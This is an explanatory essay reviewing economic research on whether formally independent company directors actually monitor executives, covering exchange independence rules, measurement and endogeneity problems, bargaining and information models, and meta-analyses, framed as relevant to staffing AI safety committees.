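# Do formally independent directors monitor management? The evidence, and what it implies for AI safety committees

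## What independence tests check and what monitoring means

A company's shareholders elect a board of directors to oversee its executives. A company must have a board to incorporate, according to *Boards of Directors as an Endogenously Determined Institution* (2003), a survey by the economists Benjamin Hermalin and Michael Weisbach. Most US boards have eight to twelve members, according to Tonello's *Board Practices and Composition in the Russell 3000 and S&P 500* (2025). The board hires the chief executive, sets his or her pay and can dismiss him or her. It also gives advice and approves or refuses the largest decisions, such as buying another company. Boards do this work part-time. Those in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, met 7.1 times on average in the year to April 2025, according to company filings analyzed by the recruitment firm Spencer Stuart (2025).

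US stock exchanges do not let a company call a director independent if he or she has any of a list of ties to it, such as a job there or a large payment from it. The reasoning is that people whose income depends on a chief executive will not stand up to one. People without such ties may not do so either, and economists have done much research on whether they do. The question also matters for AI developers, because some have given a board committee the job of overseeing the safety of their models, and someone must decide who can sit on it. A fixed independence test could be borrowed from company law, but it would help only if directors who pass it are more likely to check executives.

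### Monitoring and advising

Monitoring means checking on executives and acting on the findings, by questioning them, refusing a proposal, correcting a mistake, cutting pay or dismissing someone. Advising means helping the same executives decide well. Fracassi and Tate expect a well-functioning board to do both in *External Networking and Internal Firm Governance*, as does nearly everyone who writes on the subject.

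Directors use the same information to advise and to monitor, and most of it comes from the chief executive. Suppose a chief executive's new product is failing. To get useful advice, he has to tell the directors how badly it is going, but that account is also the best evidence for dismissing him. If he expects them to use it that way, he will tell them less, and they will be worse at both advising and monitoring. A second, more ordinary problem is that a director who helped shape a plan later has to judge whether it was any good.

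So a director with no connection to management may be a stricter judge and a less well-informed one. If a study finds no overall difference between boards with many outsiders and boards with few, the reason may be that a gain in monitoring and a loss in advice roughly cancel out. Surveys of executives are also hard to interpret. Only 22% of the chief executives in a 2025 Spencer Stuart survey said their boards gave them effective support, but one would expect a chief executive to be unhappy with either a negligent board or a demanding one.

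### What a bright-line test checks

A bright-line test disqualifies a director for any one of several specified ties, whatever the circumstances. The best-known examples are the rules that the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) and Nasdaq adopted after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed in response to accounting frauds at Enron and other companies. Under the NYSE's current rules (2026), independent directors must hold a majority of board seats and every seat on the audit, compensation and nominating committees. Five kinds of tie disqualify a director. The first is having worked for the company within the last three years, or having a close relative who was one of its executive officers in that time. The second is the director or a close relative having received more than $120,000 directly from the company in any twelve months of the last three years, excluding directors' fees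 and pensions. The third is certain links with the company's auditor. The fourth is an arrangement in which one of the company's executives sits on the pay committee of a firm where the director or a close relative is an executive. The fifth arises when the company's dealings with another business exceed $1 million or 2% of that business's revenue, whichever is greater, and the director works there or a close relative is an executive officer there.

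Boards may not waive these conditions, as FindLaw's *SEC Expected to Approve Final NYSE Corporate Governance Listing Standards* explains. The board must also find that the director has no "material relationship" with the company, which in principle requires judgement. Two things weaken this second step. The director's own colleagues, normally including the chief executive, make the finding, and they can base it on another fixed list. According to S&P Global's *Director Independence*, the company's board applied "objective categorical standards" and found everyone who had served in 2024 independent except the current and previous chief executives. A director who passes the bright-line test and receives the board's finding is formally independent, whatever other ties he or she has.

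The two exchanges set different limits, so the same director can pass on one and fail on the other. Suppose a director runs a consultancy with revenue of $5 million, and the company buys $500,000 of advice from it in a year. The director passes on the NYSE, where the limit is $1 million. Nasdaq's limit is $200,000 or 5% of the recipient's revenue, whichever is more, according to Securities Lawyer 101's *When is a NYSE and NASDAQ Director independent?* In this case that is $250,000, so the director fails. Both exchanges also once raised the threshold for direct pay from $100,000 to $120,000 to match a figure in federal disclosure rules, as Mondaq's *NYSE And Nasdaq Modify Bright Line Tests For Director Independence* reported. A director receiving $110,000 a year could therefore become eligible without any change in the relationship.

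What the lists omit matters more than where they set the limits. Fracassi and Tate found links between directors and chief executives at S&P 1500 companies through shared seats on other boards, past jobs at the same outside firm, and shared education, charities and leisure activities. None of these links disqualifies a director, and neither does friendship. Under the NYSE rules, a company's gifts to a charity that a director runs do not count as payments, although the company must disclose large ones. Owning a large stake in the company does not by itself disqualify a director, because the exchange is concerned with independence from management, and a large shareholder may have more reason than anyone to watch the executives. A former chief executive can qualify as independent three years after leaving. It also makes no difference who was running the company when the director joined.

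The $120,000 limit excludes directors' fees, and the average S&P 500 director received $336,352 in total compensation in Spencer Stuart's latest count. A director who wants to keep that income has a reason to stay on good terms with whoever influences renomination, and no version of the test covers this incentive.

The exchange concedes in its commentary that no rule could anticipate every conflict of interest. But the test checks for the absence of certain ties, so a director could pass it and still say nothing at board meetings for ten years.

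### How researchers measure monitoring

Board meetings are private, so researchers can seldom observe monitoring directly. Instead, they look for signs of it in public data, all of which can be misleading.

The measure closest to the idea is turnover-performance sensitivity: how much more likely a chief executive is to be dismissed when the company does badly. In its simplest form a researcher estimates

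$$P(\text{dismissal}) = a + bR + cI + d(R \times I)$$

where $R$ is the company's recent share return and $I$ is the share of board seats that independent directors hold. A negative $b$ means that poor returns raise the chance of dismissal. If more independent boards react more strongly to poor returns, $d$ is negative as well, and $d$ is the number everyone wants to know.

Dismissal is a weak measure of monitoring because it is rare and extreme. Adams's *Boards, and the Directors Who Sit on Them* lists replacing chief executives among a board's uncommon tasks and assessing them among its common ones. Companies also often describe a firing as a retirement, so researchers have to guess which it was from the executive's age and the wording of the announcement. Dismissal data also miss cases where a board gets what it wanted by giving a sharp warning in private.

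Two more measures of monitoring are based on the chief executive's pay. The first is the level of pay, on the theory that a weak board overpays. But pay can also be high because the company is large, or because the job is risky and good candidates have other offers. The second is pay-performance sensitivity, meaning how much a chief executive's wealth changes when the share price changes. A chief executive who owns 1% of the shares gains $10 for every $1,000 that shareholders gain. Researchers usually attribute higher sensitivity to a stricter board, but a founder with a large stake has high sensitivity whatever the directors do. Low sensitivity could come from a lax board, or from an attentive one that has less need of financial incentives.

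Acquisitions are attractive to study because they are large, they have a public date, and the board normally has to approve them. The usual method takes the change in the buyer's share price over the few days around the announcement and subtracts the movement of the market. If investors think the company is overpaying, the price falls. The method cannot measure deals that directors talked the chief executive out of, though preventing those may be the best monitoring. The price can also react to other things investors infer from the bid, for instance that the company's existing business can no longer grow.

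Restatements, in which a company corrects figures it has already published, and records of misconduct, such as lawsuits and regulators' penalties, are imperfect evidence of poor monitoring because they include only the problems that came to light. A company whose fraud is never discovered has the same record as an honest one, and a vigilant audit committee that finds an old error will cause a restatement that a less careful committee would not. A cluster of restatements soon after new directors arrive can therefore be a sign of better monitoring.

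The remaining measure is company value, which researchers often measure by Tobin's Q, a company's market value divided by the approximate cost of replacing its assets. Q has the advantage of covering everything a board does, but it doesn't isolate monitoring. A higher Q may come from better monitoring, better advice, a patent or a good year for the industry. Q also measures value to investors, so it may barely reflect risks that fall mainly on other people.

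No single measure here deserves much trust. A finding is more convincing when several of them agree, particularly if they fail in different ways.

### Endogeneity

Even with a perfect measure of monitoring, researchers would face the problem that directors are not assigned to companies at random. Boards are chosen in response to the same conditions that shape company results, which economists call endogeneity.

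Suppose a company has ten directors, six of them independent. It loses its biggest customer, its share price halves, and shareholders force it to replace two insiders with independent directors. The board is now 80% independent, but the company performs badly for the next two years because it still lacks that customer's business. Anyone who compares it with competitors that had no such trouble will find more independence alongside worse performance. They would find this correlation even if the new directors had saved the company from bankruptcy.

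Bias also arises because company performance affects who sits on the board. Hermalin and Weisbach concluded in their survey that boards change with the chief executive's bargaining power relative to the existing directors, and that company performance is among the main influences on those changes. After several good years, a chief executive is in a strong position to get the directors he wants. Good results are then associated with friendlier boards, even though the friendliness did not cause them.

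Both effects pull the measured relation between independence and performance downwards. The survey's main finding on the subject, that board composition has no relation to corporate performance, could therefore mean that independent directors make no difference, or equally that they help but troubled companies appoint more of them. *The Role of Boards of Directors in Corporate Governance* (Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach, 2008) suggests reading the findings of many board studies as the combined result of how companies select directors and what the directors then do. To separate the two, a researcher needs a natural experiment, in which an outside event, such as a new rule or a director's death, changes a board for reasons unrelated to the company's performance.

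### A ratio that hardly moves

Most of the older research measures independence by the independence ratio, the share of a board's seats held by formally independent directors. In the United States this ratio has almost stopped changing. Spencer Stuart found that the S&P 500 average was 84% in 2011 and 86% in 2021. In its newest count, which covers 488 companies that filed between May 2024 and April 2025, the average was again 86%, or 9.2 of 10.7 seats, compared with 78% twenty-seven years earlier.

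The companies behind this steady average have little room to differ from one another. On 65% of these boards the chief executive is the only director who is not independent, and since chief executives nearly always have a seat, a board of average size cannot be much more than 91% independent. Mishra notes the same ceiling in *Proxy Season 2026*, and adds that companies in the much broader Russell 3000 still have a lower share of independent directors than those in the S&P 500. The ratio may therefore still be of some use for smaller companies, and in data from before the exchange rules took effect.

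The share of independent directors is a weak research variable for large companies today, partly because it varies little among them. Other things equal, halving the spread of the ratio across companies doubles the uncertainty about its effect. The remaining variation also partly reflects board size. Where the chief executive is the only insider on a board of $n$ people, the ratio is $1 - 1/n$, so a board of ten scores 90% and a board of twelve scores 92%, although the larger board is no more independent of management. Hermalin and Weisbach report that larger boards go with worse performance, so a researcher who doesn't properly account for size could easily attribute the worse performance to independence.

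Fracassi and Tate document a sharp rise from 2002 to 2005 in the share of S&P 1500 directors who passed the independence test, as companies without a majority of independent directors caught up with the rest. Over the same years, the proportion of independent directors with outside ties to the chief executive stayed roughly constant, averaging about 15% across their sample.

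## Why a director who passes the test might not monitor: the economic models

A formally independent director might go easy on a chief executive because of a tie to him. Economists have also modeled reasons that require no tie. In one model, a chief executive who has done well gets more lenient overseers. In another, the directors are willing to be strict, but the chief executive stops sharing information with them.

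### Learning and bargaining

The first model, from *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO* (Hermalin and Weisbach, 1998), starts with a board that is unsure how good its chief executive is. The directors revise their estimate after seeing the company's results, and replace him if they expect a replacement to do better. If they expect him to do better than a replacement, he can bargain, because the company would lose by his leaving. He and the existing directors then negotiate, openly or tacitly, his pay and who fills the vacant seats. The resulting board decides how closely to monitor him. He dislikes being monitored because it could get him fired, so he bargains for less monitoring as well as more pay.

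An invented example shows why the directors might agree. Suppose a chief executive is equally likely to be strong, and worth 80 to the company, or weak, and worth 40. A replacement would be worth 55 on average. Without an inquiry into which type he is, the board would keep him, for an expected value of 60. With an inquiry, it could replace him if he is weak, which raises the expected value to 67.5, so the inquiry is worth 7.5. Now suppose two good years raise the chance that he is strong to 90%. The expected value is then 76 without the inquiry and 77.5 with it. The directors lose less by giving way to him, because the inquiry is now worth only 1.5. He can also demand more, because his expected advantage over a replacement has grown from 5 to 21.

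So a more lenient board isn't necessarily a mistake, but it may still be in place when circumstances change. If the chief executive starts performing badly five years later, the directors who have to notice are the ones he helped choose when everyone was pleased with him.

The model predicts that monitoring is strictest when a new chief executive arrives and weakens as he stays, especially if he does well. It also predicts that his pay will rise and that a bad year will put his job at less risk. Hermalin and Weisbach also argued that a reform will change little if it leaves the bargaining unchanged. A rule that most directors must be formally independent narrows the list of candidates, but the chief executive can still push for the most agreeable people on it.

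A successful chief executive may use his bargaining power more to raise his pay than to get a board that monitors him less. Celentano (2020), in *How do Independent Boards Affect Shareholder Value?*, estimated a model of this kind of bargaining and found that most of the surplus goes into the chief executive's pay.

### Independence as a dislike of monitoring

Hermalin and Weisbach represent a director's lack of independence by how much he or she dislikes monitoring. Put very simply, a director makes an inquiry if

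$$pV > c + k$$

where $p$ is the chance of finding a problem, $V$ is the value of fixing it, $c$ is the ordinary cost in time and effort, and $k$ is the extra cost of acting against the chief executive.

Suppose an inquiry has a 20% chance of finding a problem worth 10 to fix and costs the director 1. The expected benefit is 2, so she inquires. If loyalty adds a cost of 1.5, the total cost is 2.5 and she doesn't, though her formal status is the same. She would still inquire if the chance of a problem rose above 25%, so loyalty in this example means she needs stronger grounds to act.

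An independence test checks for some likely causes of a high loyalty cost $k$, such as a salary from the company, but it can't measure $k$ itself. A retired employee with exacting standards might have a $k$ near zero, while a stranger who hates arguments might have a large one. The legal scholars Hill and Nili conclude in *Independence Reconceived* that directors who count as independent under current standards often don't act independently.

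*Director independence as strategic behavior* (Wagner, 2007) treats independence as something directors choose. In the model, a loyal board approves a project that loses money for shareholders but benefits the chief executive. Competent directors help the chief executive make better decisions, but the chief executive can get loyalty more easily from less competent ones. An independence test doesn't screen out such directors either.

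### Why a strict board may hear less

In the models so far, the problem has been directors' willingness to act. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira 2005, published in a journal in 2007) examines what directors know. In the model, the chief executive knows which projects are worth considering. The directors can work out which is best only if they know what those projects are, and they often depend on him to tell them. His favorite project differs from the one that is best for shareholders, and he also values making the decision himself. After he has shared or withheld the information, the board chooses how hard to monitor. If monitoring succeeds, the board imposes its own choice; otherwise he decides, with whatever advice the directors give him.

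Here is a simplified version with invented numbers. Good advice is worth 3 to the chief executive and staying in control is worth 20. A strict board will overrule him 30% of the time if he tells it what he knows, and 10% of the time if he doesn't. Telling it means an expected loss of 4 (20% of 20), which is more than the advice is worth, so he keeps quiet. A board half as strict would overrule him 15% of the time if informed and 5% if not. Telling that board means an expected loss of only 2, so he talks. The less strict board therefore overrules him more often than the strict one (15% against 10%), and does so with more information.

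In the full model he shares his information when

$$\sigma_M^2-\sigma_\varepsilon^2 \;\ge\; I\sigma_\varepsilon^2\,(b-\sigma_\varepsilon^2)$$

$I$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how readily the board monitors, and $b$ is the value he puts on control. His uncertainty about the best project is $\sigma_M^2$ without informed advice and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ with it, so the left side is his gain from being advised. On the right, $I\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ is the increase in his chance of being overruled, and the term in brackets is the control he would lose minus what he would gain from a better-informed decision. If $b$ exceeds $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$, raising $I$ increases the right side, and past some point he stops talking.

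A friendlier board is better for shareholders only in some cases. If the chief executive cares little about control, he will talk to a strict board anyway, so shareholders should want full independence. Full independence may also be best if he cares about control so much that only a very passive board would get anything out of him, because strict directors will find out what they can for themselves. A friendlier board is better when he falls between these extremes. It is also better when he cares more about control than that, if the directors can learn almost nothing except from him, because strictness is not much use without information.

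The argument also depends on the same people both advising and monitoring. Some European countries split these jobs between two boards, and Adams and Ferreira found that a board that only monitors should be fully independent. They suggested that the same reasoning may apply to audit committees. When the jobs are split, though, a chief executive who values control highly will confide in his advisers but not his monitors, who can then act only on what they learn for themselves.

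Maximum independence is therefore a poor goal for a board that relies on the chief executive for its facts, unless the board also gets better access to information. Adams and Ferreira gave the example of the Sarbanes-Oxley requirement that executives certify their companies' financial statements, which probably narrows the gap between what managers and directors know.

As in the bargaining model, $I$ describes how directors behave, not their formal status. The model is hard to test directly because outsiders can't see what a chief executive withholds. Researchers have instead looked for benefits at companies whose directors and chief executives are friends.

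### Managerial power

In both models a lenient board can serve shareholders, either by keeping a talented chief executive or by getting him to share what he knows. In *Pay without Performance* (2004), the legal scholars Lucian Bebchuk and Jesse Fried argued instead that executives have power over the directors who are supposed to bargain with them, and use it to get better terms than a real negotiation would give them.

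Part of the argument is that directors depend on the chief executive for renomination. The chief executive at least approves the list of board candidates, and shareholders almost always elect the people on it. Suppose a director owns 0.01% of the shares and the board overpays the chief executive by $5 million. Her shares lose about $500 in value, while her seat, if she is on an average S&P 500 board, brings in more than $300,000 a year. Even a director who isn't greedy can see that she would lose more money by losing her seat than by allowing the overpayment.

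The remaining reasons directors might not monitor are courtesy and habits of thought. Directors have to work together, and it is tiring to work with someone who objects at every meeting. Many directors have run companies themselves and believe that a chief executive should be left to run the company.

Reputation could counter these pressures. A director known for standing up to executives may be offered more board seats if other boards want someone like that. But if chief executives control those boards too, the same reputation will lead to fewer offers.

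Bebchuk and Fried's account and the bargaining model both predict that boards monitor a chief executive less closely the longer he stays. But the bargaining model implies that the share price should fall when he leaves, because he gained his influence by being better than any replacement, while Bebchuk and Fried's account implies it should rise, because he is entrenched.

### Nine decades of boards

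In *CEO-Board Dynamics* (2019), Graham, Kim and Leary tested these ideas on US companies listed on the NYSE and the American Stock Exchange from 1918 to 2011, excluding finance, transport and utilities. Their data cover 87,734 company-years and more than 10,000 changes of chief executive. They compared each company with itself over time, whereas earlier studies mostly compared companies with one another. Comparisons between companies can mislead, because companies where chief executives stay for decades may always have had few independent directors. They counted directors as independent if they had never been officers of the company and did not share the chief executive's surname. This definition is looser than the exchanges' because the old directories they drew on don't record business dealings.

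Much of what they found goes in the direction that the bargaining model predicts:

| Prediction | Result in Graham and colleagues |
| --- | --- |
| Independence rises when a new chief executive arrives | Up 0.58 percentage points when the successor is an insider (1920–2002) |
| Independence falls with tenure | Down about 0.15 points a year |
| It falls faster after good results | A further 0.21 points a year for a one-standard-deviation rise in return on assets |
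| Pay rises with tenure | Up 2.4% a year |
| Bad results threaten a long-serving chief executive less | Departures respond to share returns little more than half as strongly |

They also looked at 96 cases in which an insider took over because the previous chief executive had died or fallen seriously ill, so poor results are less likely to have caused the change. Independence rose by 1.62 points in these cases, although the estimate is imprecise. Independence fell after a company beat its industry, but not noticeably after the whole industry did well. This also favors learning over capture, because it is what one would expect if directors were responding to ability and not to luck.

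The effects on independence are tiny, however. On a ten-person board, ten years in office are associated with 0.15 fewer independent directors, so a difference of one seat would take roughly 70 years. A company's independence ratio when it first entered the data matters far more. It explains 38% of the variation between companies ten years later and 28% after twenty.

The timing also fits the model poorly. Directors should learn most about a chief executive in his first few years, but under chief executives promoted from within, board independence hardly changed for the first eight. Even the initial rise in independence may have a more ordinary explanation. Companies sometimes put several internal candidates on the board before choosing a successor, and the losers then leave. When Graham and colleagues excluded inside directors who joined shortly before the succession and left when it happened,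 most of the rise disappeared, but the later decline remained.

Chief executives hired from outside don't fit the bargaining model at all. The board knows least about them, so it should monitor them most strictly, yet board independence fell by 2.8 points in the year they arrived and recovered most of that over the next six years. Graham and colleagues suggest that a newcomer needs insiders to explain the company. Adams and Ferreira's emphasis on advice fits this pattern better than bargaining does.

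The evidence from deaths seems at first to favor Bebchuk and Fried. Graham and colleagues studied share prices around 336 chief executive departures caused by death or illness between 1950 and 2011. Returns were about 3 percentage points higher when the departing chief executive had served a long time, chaired the board or founded the company. Investors apparently thought these companies were better off without those chief executives. But the price could also rise because the company no longer owes a long-serving chief executive the generous future pay it had promised, in which case the original bargain might still have been sensible.

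After 2002, when the exchanges began to require independent majorities, the relation between tenure and independence almost disappeared. Each year in office now added about 0.47 percentage points more to a chief executive's probability of chairing the board than it had before. This looks like the substitution one would expect from Hermalin and Weisbach's argument about reform, with successful chief executives getting another concession because the rule blocked the first. It isn't proof, because much else in corporate governance changed in those years.

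One result supports using the independence ratio as a measure of monitoring. Companies in the lowest quarter for board independence were less likely to change chief executives after a fall in return on assets. The researchers counted every change, including ordinary retirements, so this is only a rough guide to dismissals.

The small effects of tenure are also weaker evidence against the bargaining model than they seem, because the model is about directors' willingness to monitor, and Graham and colleagues could measure only their formal status. About 35% of the board changes in the year a new chief executive takes over, and companies mostly replace those who leave with people of the same formal type. If an easygoing independent director replaces a demanding one, the proportion of independent directors stays the same. A researcher would at least need to know which directors joined under the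 current chief executive to detect the change.

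## Correlations between the share of independent directors and firm outcomes

### Dismissals and takeovers

Some of the best evidence that independent directors monitor management comes from studies of particular decisions, especially dismissals. In *Outside directors and CEO turnover*, Weisbach (1988) tested whether chief executives were more likely to lose their jobs after poor results when outsiders dominated the board. He estimated a form of the dismissal equation given earlier, using data on US companies from long before the exchanges required independent majorities. Departures followed poor performance more closely at companies with outsider-dominated boards, whether he measured performance by share returns relative to the market or by accounting figures. At companies with insider-dominated boards, departures didn't seem to depend on performance.

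Monitoring by outsiders would produce this pattern, but there are other possible explanations. Insiders may act on private information that the share price doesn't reflect, though this seems unlikely to explain much, because bad private news usually shows up in the results eventually. Companies with strong internal candidates may also put them on the board, then change chief executives when a successor is ready. Weisbach later became cautious about cause and effect. In their 2003 survey, he and Hermalin put more weight on the possibility that directors who already want to monitor choose a board structure that suits monitoring. A board dominated by the chief executive won't monitor him, whatever its formal composition.

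In a preliminary draft, Jenter and Lewellen (2010) found a much stronger link between performance and departures. Chief executives in the worst-performing fifth were 42 percentage points more likely to leave in their first five years than those in the best-performing fifth. The gap was more than 70 points at companies with high-quality boards, though board quality may involve more than independence.

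Hermalin and Weisbach's survey also describes two studies of takeovers. Byrd and Hickman (1992) found that buyers' share prices fell by an average of 0.07% over the two days around the announcement of an acquisition when at least half the buyer's directors were independent, and by 1.86% when fewer were. Cotter, Shivdasani and Zenner (1997) found that target companies' shareholders earned about 20 percentage points more when outsiders held a majority of the board. Outsiders may therefore be better at refusing overpriced deals and at holding out for a higher price, unless some other difference between the companies explains these results.

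### Company performance

If independent directors make better decisions, companies with more of them should perform better. Bhagat and Black (1998), in *The Non-Correlation between Board Independence and Long-Term Firm Performance*, looked for this relationship in a large sample of big US companies. They measured independence as the fraction of independent directors minus the fraction of insiders. A board with six independent directors, three insiders and one director with business ties to the company scores 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. Replacing an insider with an independent director raises the score by 0.2, while replacing the director with business ties raises it by 0.1.

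Bhagat and Black found that companies with low profits made their boards more independent, but found no evidence that this helped. Companies with more independent boards did no better over the long term than others on any of several measures. This comparison could hide a benefit, because low profits also affect how independent a board is (a form of endogeneity). Bhagat and Black tried to correct for this by estimating the effect of boards on performance together with the effect of performance on boards, and still found no relation.

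Even if independent directors monitor well, the effect on results could be very hard to detect. Hermalin and Weisbach explain why with two equations, which in simplified form are

$$a = \phi c + \varepsilon, \qquad p = \beta a + \eta$$

Here $c$ is the board's composition, $a$ is what the board does, $p$ is company performance, and $\varepsilon$ and $\eta$ stand for everything else that affects actions and performance. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

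$$p = \beta\phi c + \beta\varepsilon + \eta$$

A study that relates board composition directly to performance has to detect a small effect, $\beta\phi$, amid both sources of noise. Suppose independence has a correlation of 0.2 with monitoring, and monitoring has a correlation of 0.2 with performance. If nothing else links independence to performance, the correlation between them is only 0.04. A researcher would need at least 2,500 companies to distinguish that from zero with much confidence. Weisbach's study of dismissals had to detect only the link between independence and monitoring.

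### Pooling the studies

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies. In its simplest form it averages their correlations, giving larger samples more weight:

$$\bar r = \frac{\sum n_i r_i}{\sum n_i}$$

where $r_i$ is the correlation in sample $i$ and $n_i$ is the number of observations in it. This mainly reduces random error. A single sample of 250 companies has a margin of error of about 0.12 either way, so it could easily show a correlation of 0.1 when the true figure is zero. With 40,000 observations the margin is about 0.01, provided that all the samples measure the same thing. Pooling doesn't remove a bias that the studies share, such as the one from endogeneity.

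*Meta-analytic reviews of board composition, leadership structure, and financial performance* (Dalton, Daily and colleagues, 1998) pooled 54 studies containing 159 samples and 40,160 observations. The average correlation between board composition and financial performance was 0.023. If both variables are normally distributed, 50.7% of companies with above-median independence would have above-median performance, compared with 50% if there were no relation. The paper also separated the studies by company size, type of performance measure and definition of independence, and found little sign of a relation in any group.

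Later meta-analyses of particular regions give similar numbers. The table draws on a list of them in *Board of director effectiveness and informal institutions* (Solarino and Boyd, 2022), and the Asian figure comes from *Corporate boards and the performance of Asian firms* (van Essen, van Oosterhout and Carney, 2011).

| Companies covered | Year of meta-analysis | Observations | Pooled correlation |
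| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Region unspecified | 1998 | 40,160 | 0.023 |
| Nine Asian countries | 2011 | More than 160,000 | 0.03 |
| United States | 2012 | 20,316 | −0.02 |
| China | 2018 | 49,441 | −0.01 |

Prashar and Gupta (2020), in *Corporate boards and firm performance*, reached a more favorable conclusion. They pooled 330 results from 148 studies, covering 31 countries and published between 2000 and 2020, and found a statistically significant positive relation between board independence and performance. They also found positive relations for larger boards and for boards chaired by the chief executive. If the first result is a reason to add independent directors, the other two are reasons to enlarge the board and let the chief executive chair it, which hardly any advocate of independent boards would recommend. The finding on size also contradicts the US evidence that larger boards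 go with worse performance.

### Why the pooled results differ

Independence may matter more in some countries than in others. Solarino and Boyd pooled 86 articles covering 40 countries and nearly half a million observations, and compared the results with each country's laws and social norms. The relation between independence and performance was more positive where family, religion and community were more important. These informal institutions explained more of the variation than formal ones such as shareholder protection laws.

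Monitoring may not have produced this difference. Solarino and Boyd argue that strong norms make chief executives less likely to misbehave or take large risks, so independent directors can trust them more and spend less time checking on them. If so, the relation is strongest where directors have the least monitoring to do. Countries with strong norms also differ from others in many other ways, and 40 countries may be too few to separate the effects of those differences from the effect of norms.

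The studies also use different measures of independence and performance. In the magazine Chief Executive, Dalton counted at least nine definitions of an outside director and at least ten of an affiliated one, meaning a director who isn't an employee but has other ties to the company or its chief executive. One of the meta-analyses on Solarino and Boyd's list found a correlation of −0.031, but it measured performance by how much companies manipulated their earnings, so the negative correlation means that companies with more independent directors tended to manipulate earnings slightly less. The pooled figures also come mostly from simple correlations that don't adjust for company size or industry. If large companies have both more independent directors and steadier profits, size accounts for some of the correlation.

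Much of the apparent disagreement between studies disappears when effect sizes are taken into account. In a big enough sample, even a correlation of 0.03 is statistically significant, so the same result can accurately be reported as a positive relation or as almost none. *A Process Model of Board Characteristics and Firm Financial Performance* (Hasija, Zaandam and colleagues, 2026) pooled 139 studies of 45,889 companies and found some statistically significant correlations that were too small to be meaningful.

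In their analysis, what boards did was more closely related to firm outcomes than who sat on them. Boards that emphasized providing advice, outside contacts and other resources tended to encourage strategic risk-taking, which was associated with better financial results. Boards that emphasized monitoring tended to have the opposite effect. Van Essen and colleagues also found an indirect link between board independence and performance in Asia, where firms with more independent boards tended to spend more on research, and firms that spent more on research tended to perform better.

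Publication bias alone could produce correlations of this size. If the true correlation were zero and researchers carried out 200 studies of 250 companies each, about 100 would find a positive correlation and 100 a negative one, with an average size of roughly 0.05 in each group. If half the negative results were never published, the average of the rest would be about 0.017, which is most of the correlation that Dalton and colleagues found. Prashar and Gupta used only peer-reviewed articles, while van Essen and colleagues included 17 working papers among their 86 studies. But the bias need not favor independence. Journal editors may find a result of no relation more interesting because it contradicts what regulators and many investors believe.

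### Misconduct and audit committees

Board independence correlates more clearly with lower misconduct than with higher profits. *Board Independence and Corporate Misconduct* (Neville, Byron and colleagues, 2019) pooled 135 studies from more than 20 countries and found that companies with more independent boards generally had less misconduct. This included accounting fraud, regulatory violations, price-fixing and actions that led to class-action lawsuits. The correlation was weaker in more corrupt countries.

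The correlation between board independence and misconduct was about twice as large in magnitude as the one others had found between independence and performance, according to Lehigh University's *First Global Meta-Analysis of Board Independence*. If those earlier correlations were 0.02 to 0.03, this one is only about 0.04 to 0.06. But a small correlation can matter more when the outcome is rare and serious. Suppose 5% of companies commit some detectable misconduct, and half of all companies have the more independent boards. A correlation of −0.05 then means a misconduct rate of 3.9% among those companies and 6.1% among the others. A regulator would welcome a reduction of that size, about a third, even though shareholders might not notice an equally small correlation with profits.

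Neville and colleagues compared three forms of independence: independence of the whole board, independence of the audit committee, and separation of the chair and chief executive roles. Independent audit committees were most strongly associated with less misconduct, and this held regardless of how corrupt the country was.

The most obvious reason is that an audit committee has a specific job, which is to oversee financial reporting, compliance and risk. Catching accounting fraud is part of that job, so the committee's work is much more directly connected to fraud than a whole board's work is to profits. Its members also have better access to information and depend less on the chief executive for it, because outside auditors examine the accounts and can tell them what they find. Adams and Ferreira's argument for making a purely monitoring board fully independent may also apply to audit committees.

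Companies that care about compliance may also be the ones that choose independent audit committees, in which case that attitude, rather than the committee, would explain their better compliance. The current NYSE rules require fully independent audit committees, so the comparison has to use earlier years, other countries or companies outside those rules, where full independence was more of a choice.

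### Boards with only one employee

Faleye (2014), in *The costs of a (nearly) fully independent board*, compared companies whose chief executive was the only employee on the board with other companies. The sample had 20,086 annual observations of 2,900 US companies from 1998 to 2011, during which the share with such boards rose from 36% to 70%. Companies with these boards had a return on assets 0.78 percentage points lower than the others, against an average of 9.7%, and a Tobin's Q 4.2% lower. In the same analysis, the percentage of independent directors was not detectably related to return on assets. The problem therefore seems to be removing the last employee other than the chief executive from the board, an effect that could easily be hidden in an average correlation across all boards.

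Faleye proposed that boards lose information when the chief executive is the only employee director, because directors can't hear about the business from other executives on the board. This should matter most at companies that need little outside advice and whose projects are hard for outsiders to judge. Return on assets was 0.88 points lower at these companies when the chief executive was the only employee director, compared with 0.47 points at others. This looks like the problem in Adams and Ferreira's model, except that here the board has also given up its other sources of information.

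His other explanation is that the next chief executive has less chance to learn how the board works before taking over. Internally promoted chief executives without earlier board experience did worse than those with it, but only for two years. If boards had been choosing the wrong people, the gap should have lasted. Inexperience is a better explanation, and it has little to do with monitoring.

Poor performance might have caused the change in the board, so Faleye checked for this. Companies that later removed every employee director except the chief executive had earned an average return of 11.0% beforehand, not significantly different from the 11.3% at companies that kept them. When he compared each company with itself over time, he found a loss of 0.64 points. He also studied 184 companies that the new rules of the early 2000s had pushed to adopt an independent majority. Some went further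 and removed every employee except the chief executive, and their annual change in return on assets was 3.3 points worse than at the rest.

The 3.3-point estimate is suspiciously large compared with the others. The rules required an independent majority, but each company chose whether to go further, and its reasons for doing so may also have affected its profits. The consistent direction of the results is harder to dismiss. Faleye also cites research by Joseph and colleagues, who found that powerful chief executives are more likely to adopt these boards when it is in their interest. A chief executive who is the only link between the company and its directors may look well supervised but face fewer challenges.

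### Predicting outcomes and correcting pay

The studies so far mostly test one or two features of a board at a time, so they could miss combinations that matter. Researchers assembled more than 100 governance characteristics and used machine learning to predict company outcomes, according to a summary by the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute. Their method allowed for interactions between characteristics and for nonlinear effects, such as a benefit from independence that disappears when nearly all directors are independent. Adding the governance data didn't improve predictions based on other company characteristics.

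The researchers suggested that governance is very hard to measure or, more tentatively, that these characteristics matter less than people think. The failure to predict doesn't quite show that boards have no effect, because a company's size and industry may largely determine what kind of board it has, in which case the model already includes most of the information in the governance data.

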